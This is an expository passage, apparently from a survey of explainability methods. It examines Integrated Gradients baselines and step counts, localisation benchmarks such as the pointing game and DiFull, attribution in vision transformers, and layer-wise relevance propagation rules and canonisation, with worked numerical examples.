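The maximum-distance baseline turns dark pixels white and light pixels black. Every pixel then differs from the baseline by at least half the range, so none scores zero just because it matches the baseline. But this baseline is a high-contrast negative of the photograph, so it is a poor representation of missing information. Tan (2022) makes the same objection in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*. Blurring removes more detail, but the middle of a large black patch stays black, so the killer whale would probably still lose much of its score.

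A single random image leaves random gaps in the map, which suggests averaging over many of them. Expected gradients does this with a whole distribution D of baselines, usually photographs from the training data:

EG_i = average over x′ from D and α from 0 to 1 of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i

In practice, each sample uses one random photograph and one random point on the path. The scores add up to the output for x minus the average output over the baselines. In the example above, drawing (0, 0) and (1, 0) equally often would give scores of 0.25 and 0.75. Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients needs more samples than Integrated Gradients before its scores satisfy completeness, because it averages over photographs as well as points.

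Sturmfels and colleagues could not name a best baseline. They tested baselines on 1,000 photographs by removing the highest-scoring pixels. Training photographs and uniform noise did well, but the blurred baseline did equally well when pixels were removed by blurring. Choosing a baseline by eye is no more reliable. The researchers also trained a network on handwritten digits in which they had set the brightness of the top left corner to reveal the class. Expected gradients correctly highlighted the corner, but a simple edge detector, which does not use the network at all, produced a more convincing outline of the digit.

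Later work tries to choose baselines automatically. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) criticises expected gradients for treating all baselines as equally informative. The researchers compute a map for each baseline, count how many of its top pixels they must mask to lower the class score to a set fraction, and give more weight to baselines whose maps need fewer. This improved a deletion score by 19% to 36% across seven networks, but some improvement was to be expected because the weighting uses almost the same criterion as the deletion score. The overlap with labelled objects also rose, by 6% to 19%. Their baselines were black, white, two colours taken from the photograph itself and two noise images, so the result is weak evidence about expected gradients with training photographs.

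### When the input shifts

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, show how easily a baseline can go wrong. They trained a network on handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then made a second network for the same digits with pixels from −1 to 0. To do this, they kept all the weights and changed only the bias of the first layer, the constant that it adds to its weighted sums:

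b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm

Here w stands for the weights and m for the shift, which is −1 for every pixel. The change in bias exactly cancels the change in the input, so the two networks give the same outputs and gradients for every digit. Both have an accuracy of 98.3%.

Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero nevertheless gave the two networks different maps, because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. The digits are white on a black background, so the background scores zero in the first network and the fully white strokes score zero in the second. When Kindermans and colleagues used the lowest pixel value in the data as the baseline, which is black in both encodings, the maps were identical. Multiplying the gradient by the input failed in the same way as the zero baseline, since it also gives a score of zero to any pixel whose value is zero.

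They then shifted each pixel by a different amount, in the pattern of a faint hand-drawn cat, and corrected the bias again. The outputs still didn't change, but the maps for a digit now showed a cat, whether the baseline was zero or black. Kindermans and colleagues point out that people would notice a cat in an image but might miss a similar distortion in audio or text.

Tan replies that the comparison is unfair, because the black baseline shifts with the input and the zero baseline does not. When Tan shifted the zero baseline by the same amount as the input, the map did not change. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this idea as an axiom. For example, if engineers convert a temperature model from Fahrenheit to Celsius, along with the input and baseline, the attributions should not change.

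Tan also says that this remedy fails for uneven shifts, but the formula implies that it works for any shift m. If the second network satisfies f₂(x + m) = f₁(x), then moving the input and baseline by m changes neither their difference nor the gradients along the path, so the attributions stay the same. If m is a picture of a cat, for example, the correct baseline for the second network is that picture, because that is how the network encodes a blank image.

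The experiment therefore reveals a mistake in using the formula more than a flaw in the formula. The mistake is easy to make because the colour that "zero" stands for varies between networks. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, avoids the ambiguity by specifying a black image in normalised pixel values.

### How many steps to take

Software cannot compute the integral exactly, so it averages the gradients at a limited number of points. For f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the midpoints of five equal steps are 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the last two. At 1.0 the function has a corner, where software usually sets the gradient to 0. The average gradient is then 0.4, so the score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 instead of 1.

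The error is detectable because completeness requires the score to equal the change in output, which is 1, but the score is only 0.8. With 25 steps, the score would be 0.96. Four steps would give exactly 1, because two points would fall on each side of the corner, so a small change in the number of steps can increase or reduce the error by chance.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they advise adding steps if it is further off. They used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 for images, and Myana and colleagues used 200. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* used only 8, as stated in an appendix. Eight steps may be enough if the gradient changes little along the path, but the only way to know is to check the sum.

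Other tests can miss the problem. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) applied Integrated Gradients to a language model that rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. They scored the maps by removing the top words, or keeping only those, and measuring how the rating changed. The results were almost identical for any number of steps from 50 upwards, but the completeness error kept falling until about 300 steps, especially for short sentences.

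The completeness check can also miss errors because it only tests the sum of the scores. For example, if g is the function with the corner, the correct scores for g(x₁) − g(x₂) at (2, 2) with a baseline of (0, 0) are 1 and −1. Five steps give 0.8 and −0.8. Each score is 20% too small in magnitude, but the two pass the check because they still add up to the correct total of zero.

### Turning scores into a picture

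Even when the scores are accurate, their display can change what readers conclude. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the input's distance from the baseline, which completeness requires. For their ImageNet examples, Sundararajan and colleagues multiply again, scaling the photograph's pixels by the scores. With a black baseline and equal gradients, a pixel at half brightness gets half the score of a white one and appears a quarter as bright.

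For retina scans, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" shows positive scores in green and negative scores in red. The edges of lesions get positive scores and the insides get negative ones. A map of absolute values would have shown whole lesions as important and hidden this pattern.

The order of operations also matters. Suppose a pixel's red, green and blue values have attributions of 3, −3 and 0. Sturmfels and colleagues add the channels and then take the absolute value, which gives 0. Taking absolute values before adding gives 6, so the same pixel could appear either black or bright.

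They also cap scores at the 99th percentile, as Smilkov and colleagues did. On a 224 by 224 image, the top 500 or so pixels then look equally important, even if one scores 100 times as high as another. The displayed scores no longer add up to the change in output, so readers can't use the picture to compare amounts.

Explanations of text go through similar processing. Aghababaei and colleagues add up the scores of tokens that belong to the same word and group words by grammar, so that "not" and "lazy" share a score. They then hide every word whose score is below average or has the opposite sign to the overall rating. Three psychologists judged 178 of the processed texts and found that most of the relevant passages were highlighted, with false alarms in about 20% of texts. They were judging the method and the clean-up together, after the clean-up had removed all the evidence against the rating.

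### Baselines for text

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros as the baseline, even though it corresponds to no word. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so the all-zero embedding represents the extreme case of an unimportant word.

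Aghababaei and colleagues compared a baseline of zeros with the mask token, which some models learn to replace with a suitable word, the padding token, which fills unused space, and the average of all embeddings. They always kept the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. The choice of baseline made little difference. The mask baseline did slightly but consistently worse when they removed or kept the top words, but it had the smallest completeness error. They chose zeros, which did well on both measures and gave the lowest output at the baseline for most text lengths.

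*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues for using the mask token as the baseline in diffusion language models. These models learn to fill in masked tokens at every position, so they learn to treat the mask as a lack of information. Autoregressive models, which predict one token after another, have no equivalent token, and zeros or padding are out-of-distribution for them.

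These results don't necessarily conflict. Aghababaei and colleagues used a model based on RoBERTa, which was also trained on masked text, but with most of the words left visible. The model's later training to rate texts may also have changed how it responds to masks. Even for a diffusion model, only the two ends of the path occur in training. A point 40% of the way from the mask to "dog" is not the embedding of any token, although the paper describes the path as made up of states from training.

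### Other paths

Intermediate points on the straight path can cause trouble, so many researchers have replaced it with other paths. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews several options. Guided Integrated Gradients first changes the features that have small gradients, Blur Integrated Gradients gradually sharpens a blurred image, and other methods use a generative model to keep the intermediate images realistic. All of these methods still satisfy completeness if they compute the integral along their path accurately, so completeness cannot help with choosing a path either.

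Salek and Enguehard look for a path that avoids regions with large gradients where possible. They object that completeness lets large positive and negative scores cancel out, so they add an axiom requiring the absolute values of the scores to add up to the absolute change in output. They state a theorem that a path satisfies this axiom exactly when it is the shortest one, with distance measured by changes in the output.

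The function f = x₁ − x₂ contradicts the theorem. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives scores of 1 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 2, although the output doesn't change. An input can contain evidence both for and against an output, and an explanation should show both. The practical method for images only approximates the shortest path, and the user has to set a weight and a learning rate. As printed, its formula rewards large gradients instead of penalising them, so anyone reimplementing it should check the sign. In the paper's tests on photographs, the new maps still scored better than those from straight paths.

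Myana and colleagues keep the straight path and black baseline, but at each step they divide the change in output among the pixels according to a softmax of the squared gradients. This removes the factor (x_i − x′_i), so black pixels can get credit. Pixels that don't affect the output can also get credit, because softmax weights are never exactly zero. The average improvement on tests of how well the scores rank pixels was only 0.44%. Stability under tiny changes to the input improved about 47-fold over the next-best method, but this result is weaker than it sounds, because a method that always spread the credit evenly would be even more stable.

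Martino and Tschiatschek (2026, *FRInGe*) avoid choosing a baseline image. Building on an idea of Tan's, they define "no information" as an output that gives every class the same probability. Their method changes the photograph step by step until the network's prediction is close to that output, then adds up the gradients along the way. It had the best average of eleven methods on five of six networks on one measure, which compares the size of the attribution scores with changes in the network's confidence. On the usual insertion and deletion tests, Blur Integrated Gradients did better than the other existing methods, perhaps because those tests also used blur.

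This method still has a baseline, the image where the search ends, which differs for every photograph and may not give equal probabilities. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned that tiny, carefully chosen changes can produce a baseline with the right output but misleading scores. Partly for this reason, Martino and Tschiatschek add smoothness penalties, much as Fong and Vedaldi did for masks. The strength of the smoothing and the limit on step size affected Martino and Tschiatschek's tuning score most.

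### Whether baseline dependence is a defect

Martino and Tschiatschek, like Tran and colleagues, treat dependence on the baseline as a weakness to reduce. Kindermans and colleagues want a general way to tell which baselines are reliable, rather than deciding case by case. Sarpong and Commey disagree with this framing. They argue that maps with different baselines are answers to different questions.

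The multiplication example supports them. Completeness requires the scores to add up to 1 with a baseline of (0, 0) and to −3 with a baseline of (2, 2), so no complete method can give the same scores in both cases. Anyone who wants scores that don't depend on the baseline must either give up completeness or get everyone to use the same baseline.

Their argument works best when the field has a sensible comparison. A doctor might ask why a patient's risk is higher than a healthy person's, so a healthy blood sugar level is a better baseline than zero. Martino and Tschiatschek cite a particle physics study in which a baseline averaged over ordinary background events gave more meaningful scores than a baseline of zeros. They also note that their own method could start from a tie between two classes, which would suit someone asking why a network chose "dog" over "tennis ball".

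The complaint is stronger when several baselines are meant to answer the same question. Researchers have proposed black, blurred and noise images to represent missing information. If the resulting maps disagree about a killer whale, they can't all show what matters compared with no information. Reporting that the baseline was black lets readers know how the map was calculated, but black is still informative to a network that recognises killer whales partly by their colour.

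Papers also need to state the baseline, because the scores are relative to it. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) reports using the default baseline in Captum, a software library, so readers must look up the code to learn what it is. For a related method, the same study replaced every token with token 0, the first in the model's vocabulary, which in GPT-2 is an exclamation mark.

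## Localisation tests and the resolution of the map

Integrated Gradients computes a score for every pixel. Most other popular methods compute far fewer scores and spread them over the photograph. This affects both how precise a map looks and how well it does in localisation tests.

Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 is a typical case. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the network's last convolutional layer has a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so Grad-CAM computes 49 scores, one for every 1,024 pixels. Software then enlarges the grid 32 times in each direction, usually by bilinear interpolation, which changes the score gradually from one cell centre to the next.

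RISE gives each pixel its own score, but its random masks start as 7 by 7 grids. Each mask hides or shows regions about 32 pixels wide, so it nearly always treats neighbouring pixels alike. LIME gives the same score to a whole superpixel, whose border follows edges in the photograph. A LIME map can therefore have a crisp outline that comes from the segmentation step rather than from the network.

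The size of the occluding square limits the resolution of an occlusion map. Smaller squares and smaller steps give finer maps but need more runs of the network. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight image classifiers. Occlusion took an average of 11 seconds per photograph, while Grad-CAM took less than 0.03 seconds.

### What stretching hides

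Interpolated values look like measurements. If two neighbouring cells score 1 and 0, the stretched map fades smoothly over the 32 pixels between their centres, although nobody computed a score for any of those pixels. The first cell's score might come from a single thin edge somewhere in that cell.

Stretching also assumes that each cell describes the part of the photograph beneath it. This is only roughly true, because a value in a late layer can depend on a much larger area. Nishankar and colleagues found a network, EfficientViT, where the assumption seems to fail. It ends in a 7 by 7 grid, but its earlier layers mix information from all positions. For the larger of two versions, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the box around the object in 55% of photographs, compared with 61% for a random point.

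Grad-CAM scored 100% in the same test on three other networks. But the test was easy, because the boxes covered 59% of the photograph on average and were usually near the centre. Almost any smooth blob with a peak near the middle would do well.

Nishankar and colleagues then measured how much of each map's total score fell within the exact outline of the object. On this measure, Grad-CAM's three perfect results dropped to 0.51, 0.55 and 0.60. An uninformative map would score 0.18. VarGrad, a pixel-level method that measures how much the gradient varies under added noise, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

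They conclude that the box test badly overstated Grad-CAM's success. They are probably right, but they changed two things at once, replacing the box with an outline and the peak with the whole map. A coarse map spills over the edge of a thin object even when its peak is in the right place, so the outline test penalises low resolution, which the box test tends to hide. Both tests measure localisation, so neither can show which map is more faithful.

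### Four photographs in a grid

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, avoid boxes and outlines altogether. They arrange four photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid, run the network on the whole grid and explain its score for one of the classes. They use only photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence on their own. The localisation score is

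L = positive attribution in the right photograph / positive attribution in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. The test requires very little resolution, since a map with only four values could score 1.

A map can score low on a localisation test and still be correct. In one grid with two breeds of dog, features of the second dog influenced the network's score for the first, so a map that highlights both dogs may be faithful.

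Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter version, called DiFull, in which the convolutional layers process each photograph separately and each photograph gets its own classification head (the last part of the network, which turns features into class scores). The score being explained comes from one head, so the other three photographs cannot affect it. The top left and bottom right photographs belong to the same class, so the test can catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it.

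Grad-CAM fails this test by highlighting both photographs of the class. The reason is that it averages the gradient over a whole feature grid and applies this one weight everywhere. Take a simplified case with a single feature grid that has one value per photograph:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | L for top left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature value | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | |
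| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Gradient × input | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM (weight 0.25) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 |

Multiplying each value by its gradient gives the disconnected photographs a score of zero, because their gradients are zero. Integrated Gradients passes the test for the same reason. Occlusion also does well, because covering a disconnected photograph leaves the output unchanged.

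RISE does poorly because pixels that happen to share masks with the right photograph also get credit. Some of this noise may come from Rao and colleagues using 1,000 masks, compared with 4,000 or 8,000 in the original RISE paper.

A faithful method must pass DiFull, but passing is far from enough to show that a method is faithful. As Rao and colleagues acknowledge, the test cannot check the scores inside the correct photograph, so a map that coloured that photograph evenly would pass.

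### The same layer for every method

Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer and Integrated Gradients to the pixels. Rao and colleagues argue that comparing them this way is unfair, because Grad-CAM then explains only the classification head while Integrated Gradients explains the whole network. They applied every method at the pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. For the two later layers, they treated the layer's activations as the input and everything before the layer as preprocessing.

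At the input pixels, gradient-based methods did poorly on the ordinary grid test. Their positive scores were almost as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. Grad-CAM did no better at the pixels, and its median localisation score on VGG19 was below the 0.25 that a uniform map would get. At the last layer, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did about as well as Grad-CAM.

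The extended study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), found the same trend in seven convolutional networks. The main exception was layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards using special rules. One version did well at every depth.

Some of the agreement at the last layer follows from algebra. The ResNets and most of the other networks average over all positions immediately after this layer. The gradient of a logit is then the same everywhere in a feature grid, so averaging it, as Grad-CAM does, doesn't change it. If the scores are summed over all the feature grids, gradient × input has the same positive values as Grad-CAM. So does Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, because the gradient stays constant along the path. The agreement on the VGG networks is more informative,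 since their classification heads are more complicated.

A map from a late layer usually localises better than one from an earlier layer, but it is coarser and leaves most of the network unexplained.

### Smoothing a finished map

Rao and colleagues also tried blurring pixel-level maps after computing them, using a kernel K pixels wide with a standard deviation of K/4. On VGG11 and VGG19, pixel-level Integrated Gradients maps blurred with K = 257 scored higher on the grid test than Grad-CAM at the last layer.

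Smoothed maps also tended to succeed and fail on the same images as Grad-CAM. The table shows the rank correlation between the localisation scores of pixel-level maps and those of Grad-CAM at the last layer, from the 2023 study:

| Method and network | No blur | K = 17 | K = 65 | K = 129 | K = 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients, ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
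| Gradient × input, VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input, ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Smoothing helps because it lets positive and negative scores cancel out. Suppose the pixels in the right photograph score 5, −3, 4 and −2, and those in a wrong one score 5, −5, 4 and −4. The positive scores add up to 9 in each photograph, so L is 0.5. Averaging within each photograph first gives 1 for every pixel in the right one and 0 in the wrong one, so L rises to 1. Taking absolute values before averaging would prevent the cancellation, and L would be only 0.44.

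Smoothing hardly improves gradient × input on ResNet152. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, which recentres values inside the network around zero. They argue that this makes the signs of the scores close to random and moves the useful information into constants that gradient × input ignores. Adding batch normalisation to a VGG network also removed the benefit of smoothing, which supports the claim that batch normalisation is responsible.

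According to the 2023 study, smoothing needs "no selection of hyperparameters", but kernel width is a hyperparameter, and the table shows how much it matters. The widest kernel is wider than a single 224-pixel photograph in the grid. The high score of a map blurred this much is good evidence that the noisy map contained useful information. The blurred map may identify the right photograph, but it gives little evidence about which part of that photograph mattered, let alone which pixel.

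### The pointing game

The pointing game reduces a map to its highest point. If the point lies on an object of the class being explained, the map scores a hit, and the accuracy is the number of hits divided by hits plus misses. Fong and colleagues released a software library, TorchRay, with their own implementations of the test and several methods. They used two collections of photographs with labelled objects, PASCAL VOC and COCO, and reported these accuracies in per cent:

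| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

Always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.6% on VOC without using the network or the image's content. With VGG16, extremal perturbations beat Grad-CAM by 1.4 points on VOC, but they lose in the other three comparisons. A subset of difficult VOC images separates methods that use the network and the image from the centre baseline much better. On this subset, the centre drops to 42.4%, while with VGG16 Grad-CAM gets 74.0% and extremal perturbations get 76.1%.

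An extremal mask is nearly binary, so it has no single highest point. Fong and colleagues therefore computed masks covering 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of each VOC photograph and added them up. They blurred the sum with a standard deviation of 9% of the image's shorter side, about 20 pixels for a 224-pixel image.

Without the blur, several pixels would often tie for the highest value. If each mask lay inside the next larger one, every pixel in the smallest mask, about 1,250 on a 224 by 224 image, would have a total of 4. With the blur, the highest value falls on a point surrounded by many other selected pixels. This point tends to be well inside the region, where it is more likely to hit the object, but the network may not depend on it more than on the rest of the mask.

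The score therefore measures the masks together with the conversion, not extremal perturbations as defined, because the conversion adds up masks of fixed areas and never applies the threshold on the class score. Fong and colleagues also used knowledge of the data to choose the areas. For COCO, they used smaller masks, from 1.8% to 10% of the image, because its objects are smaller.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes another version of the pointing game, which divides the total score inside the object's box by the total over the whole map. Binary masks would not need blurring for this version, because it uses total scores and does not require a peak.

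Even with a perfect conversion, a miss can be correct, as with the classifier that used the road to recognise a car. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) points out that such misses may be the most revealing. It still describes the game as useful for comparing settings of one method, if nobody assumes that the highest-scoring setting gives the best explanation.

### Heat maps for chest X-rays

Localisation matters more directly when a doctor uses a heat map to find a disease. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a benchmark, led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta, that tested seven heat-map methods on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding as the reference, and three others outlined them independently to measure human performance.

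Grad-CAM with the DenseNet121 network was generally the best combination. On average, its overlap with the reference was still about a quarter lower than the three radiologists', and it did nearly 30% worse than they did in a pointing test. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76%, but Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on two of the ten findings.

Small findings and those with complicated shapes were the hardest to localise. The researchers suspect that low resolution is part of the cause, because software stretches a 14 by 14 Grad-CAM grid over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. Each cell then covers a square about 143 pixels across, which is far too coarse for a thin tube.

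The researchers had to smooth the maps from other methods before they could measure their overlap. For Integrated Gradients, they tuned the filter width on separate X-rays and chose 100 pixels for DenseNet121 and 50 for two other networks. The comparison therefore also depends on how well this tuning worked.

The benchmark shows that doctors should not use these maps as outlines of disease. It cannot show whether the maps are unfaithful, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether the fault lies with the network, the explanation method or both.

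### Patches in vision transformers

Vision transformers have a resolution limit built into their input, because they cut the image into patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turn each patch into a token. Attention layers then mix information between tokens, and many of these networks base their prediction on an extra class token. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies methods designed for convolutional networks to vision transformers by discarding the class token, arranging the other 196 tokens in a 14 by 14 grid and stretching the resulting map.

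Choosing the layer for Grad-CAM is harder in a transformer. Nishankar and colleagues could not use the final patch tokens of ViT-B/16 because its classifier reads only the class token, so the patch tokens there have no gradient. They used a step at the start of the last block instead. Two implementations of Grad-CAM still differed in how much the map changed when the input changed slightly, with average values of 1.94 and 0.27. The researchers attribute the difference to the software and the exact layer.

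Computing a map from pixel gradients does not remove the patches. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found visible 16 by 16 squares in maps made this way.

*JAFAR* (2025) uses a trained network to enlarge the 14 by 14 features to 224 by 224 before applying Grad-CAM. The maps look much sharper, but two other trained upsamplers failed to produce meaningful maps in the same test. A sharp outline may therefore come as much from the upsampler as from the classifier.

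Smaller patches give a finer grid, but they require a different network. In *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers* (2026), medical classifiers with 2-pixel patches had more focused attention maps than those with 28-pixel patches. The networks with large patches also misclassified the example images, so their less focused maps may partly reflect poor classification.

Feeding more patches to an existing network also leaves each token with a smaller share of attention, because attention weights add up to 1. *Spread Too Thin* (Bruce, 2026) tested 11 public models with sixteen times as many patches as in training. Rescaling the attention scores recovered part of the lost performance, but no model got back to its original level.

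*Vision Transformers Through the Looking Glass* (Kubaty, Blazhko and colleagues, 2026) introduces SeeFine, a method that gets around this without retraining. It centres a patch on every pixel. With 16-pixel patches, this produces 256 shifted copies of the usual grid. Patches exchange information directly only within their own copy, and one class token connects all the copies.

If all attention scores are equal, the class token's share of its own attention is 1/197 in an ordinary network with 196 patches. With 50,176 patches, it would fall to 1/50,177. SeeFine restores the share by adding log(50,176/196), or about 5.5, to the class token's score.

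SeeFine reduced the median error in matching points from 4.33 pixels to 0.80 in a test on 100 photographs that the researchers had shifted or distorted in known ways. It also made six classifiers slightly more accurate, by up to 1.13 percentage points, whereas using overlapping patches alone made most models worse. These results are strong evidence that the original weights can support finer maps. But the change in accuracy shows that SeeFine alters some predictions, so its map explains the network as SeeFine runs it, which may differ from the deployed network.

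## Layer-wise relevance propagation and its layer-by-layer rules

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output being explained, usually a logit, into shares called relevance. Each neuron passes its relevance back to the neurons that feed into it, until all of it reaches the input. Most versions aim for conservation, meaning that the total relevance is the same in every layer. One version of LRP localised well at every depth in Rao and colleagues' tests.

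### Four rules for one neuron

Suppose neuron j receives a contribution z_ij from input i, which is the input's activation times its weight. If z_j is the sum of the contributions and R_j is the neuron's relevance, the basic rule is

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

This rule is unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9 to an output of 0.1, and that output has a relevance of 1, the inputs receive relevances of 30 and −29. The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the magnitude of the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the inputs receive 15 and −14.5, and half of the relevance is lost.

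The gamma rule increases every positive weight by a factor of 1 + γ before sharing out the relevance. The alpha-beta rule shares relevance separately among positive and negative contributions, multiplies the two results by α and −β, and requires α − β = 1. (Some papers absorb the minus sign into β and write α + β = 1.)

Take a neuron with positive activations as inputs, contributions of 3 and −1, an output of 2 and a relevance of 2:

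| Rule | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.5 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |

The second input looks irrelevant with α = 1 and β = 0, but with α = 2 and β = 1 it counts as evidence against the output, half as strong as the evidence for it. Both versions conserve relevance, so we can't use conservation to choose between them, just as we can't use completeness to choose between baselines.

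LRP is a family of methods, some of which have other names. Sarpong and Commey note that the epsilon rule matches gradient × input on ReLU networks without bias terms. The alpha-beta rule with α = 1 is the same as Excitation Backprop, and the gamma rule approaches it as γ grows.

Researchers have also chosen different rules for different networks. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2 worked well on CaffeNet, while α = 1 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) combines rules within one network, using epsilon near the output, gamma in the middle and a special rule for pixels near the input.

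### One rule throughout or several

Composites, which use different rules in different layers, became common because their relevance maps looked better. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) tested whether they also score better. Its composites use the basic or epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. Some also use a flat rule at the input, which divides relevance equally among a neuron's inputs.

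Each rule has a weakness when used alone. The basic rule gives noisy maps in deep networks, as plain gradients do. The alpha-beta rule gives smoother maps, but they barely depend on the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, its maps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" highlighted the same areas. The composites, which use different rules in different layers, gave the two classes different maps.

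Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured the share of positive relevance inside the object's bounding box, which they call μ. They then multiplied it by the image's area and divided it by the box's area, which gives small objects more weight. A uniform map scores 1 on this weighted measure, μ_w:

| Rules | PASCAL VOC, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic throughout | 2.128 | 1.347 |
| α = 1 throughout | 1.486 | 1.609 |
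| α = 2 throughout | 1.843 | 1.702 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.664 | 1.704 |
| Composite, α = 2 | 2.475 | 1.797 |
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at input | 2.716 | 1.902 |

They conclude that using a composite matters more than fine-tuning the parameters. This is clearly true on VOC, where many photographs contain several classes and a map that ignores the class does badly. On ImageNet, the two changes add nearly the same amount: 0.095 for switching from α = 1 throughout to the matching composite, and 0.093 for changing α from 1 to 2. Without the adjustment for size, α = 2 throughout scores 0.706, higher than the 0.693 for the composite with α = 2 and no flat rule.

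Such scores rest on the assumption that the network relies on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested this by replacing the pixels either inside the object's bounding box or in the rest of the photograph with average values. Replacing the object lowered the class logit more than replacing the rest did, which supports the assumption on average but not for every photograph.

The rules also affect the resolution of the maps. For the same network and logit, using the flat rule only at the input gives maps with fine local features, while using it in every convolutional layer gives a coarse blob.

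### Two ways to write the same network

After training, batch normalisation applies a fixed shift and scale, so engineers can keep it as a separate step or merge it into the neighbouring layer. Merging doesn't change the network's outputs, but it may change the LRP maps.

Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron, and normalisation then turns their sum z into 3 − z. The output and its relevance are both 1. If the software passes relevance through the normalisation step unchanged and then applies the alpha-beta rule with α = 1, the first input gets 1 and the second gets 0.

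After merging, the contributions are −3 and 1, plus a constant of 3. The same rule now gives the first input 0, the second 0.25 and the constant 0.75. The two maps highlight opposite inputs. The merged version is more accurate, because the first input lowers the output.

Layer-wise relevance propagation lacks a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, which requires that networks computing the same function get the same explanation. Integrated Gradients has this property because gradients depend only on the function.

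Canonisation rewrites a network in a standard form without changing its function. For a layer with weights w and bias b, followed by normalisation with mean m, variance v, learned weight g and learned bias h, the merged layer has

w_new = s × w and b_new = s × (b − m) + h, where s = g / √(v + δ)

and δ is a small constant. Merging is harder in DenseNets, where a ReLU separates the normalisation from the next layer. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, swap the two steps and replace the ReLU with a unit whose threshold depends on the normalisation. As printed, their formula for this unit has a stray minus sign when g is negative, so anyone reimplementing it should check that the network's outputs stay the same.

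Pahde and colleagues compared maps before and after canonisation on photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. For faithfulness, they blurred regions in order of relevance and tracked the class score. For localisation, they measured the share of relevance inside the object's box. Higher is better for both:

| Network and rules | Faithfulness, before and after | Localisation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
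| VGG-16, composite with α = 1 | 0.36, 0.39 | 0.64, 0.71 |
| ResNet-18, composite with α = 1 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.65, 0.69 |
| DenseNet-121, Excitation Backprop | 0.15, 0.31 | 0.53, 0.73 |
| EfficientNet-B0, composite with α = 1 | 0.28, 0.30 | 0.69, 0.79 |
| EfficientNet-B0, composite with α = 2 | 0.29, 0.20 | 0.79, 0.73 |
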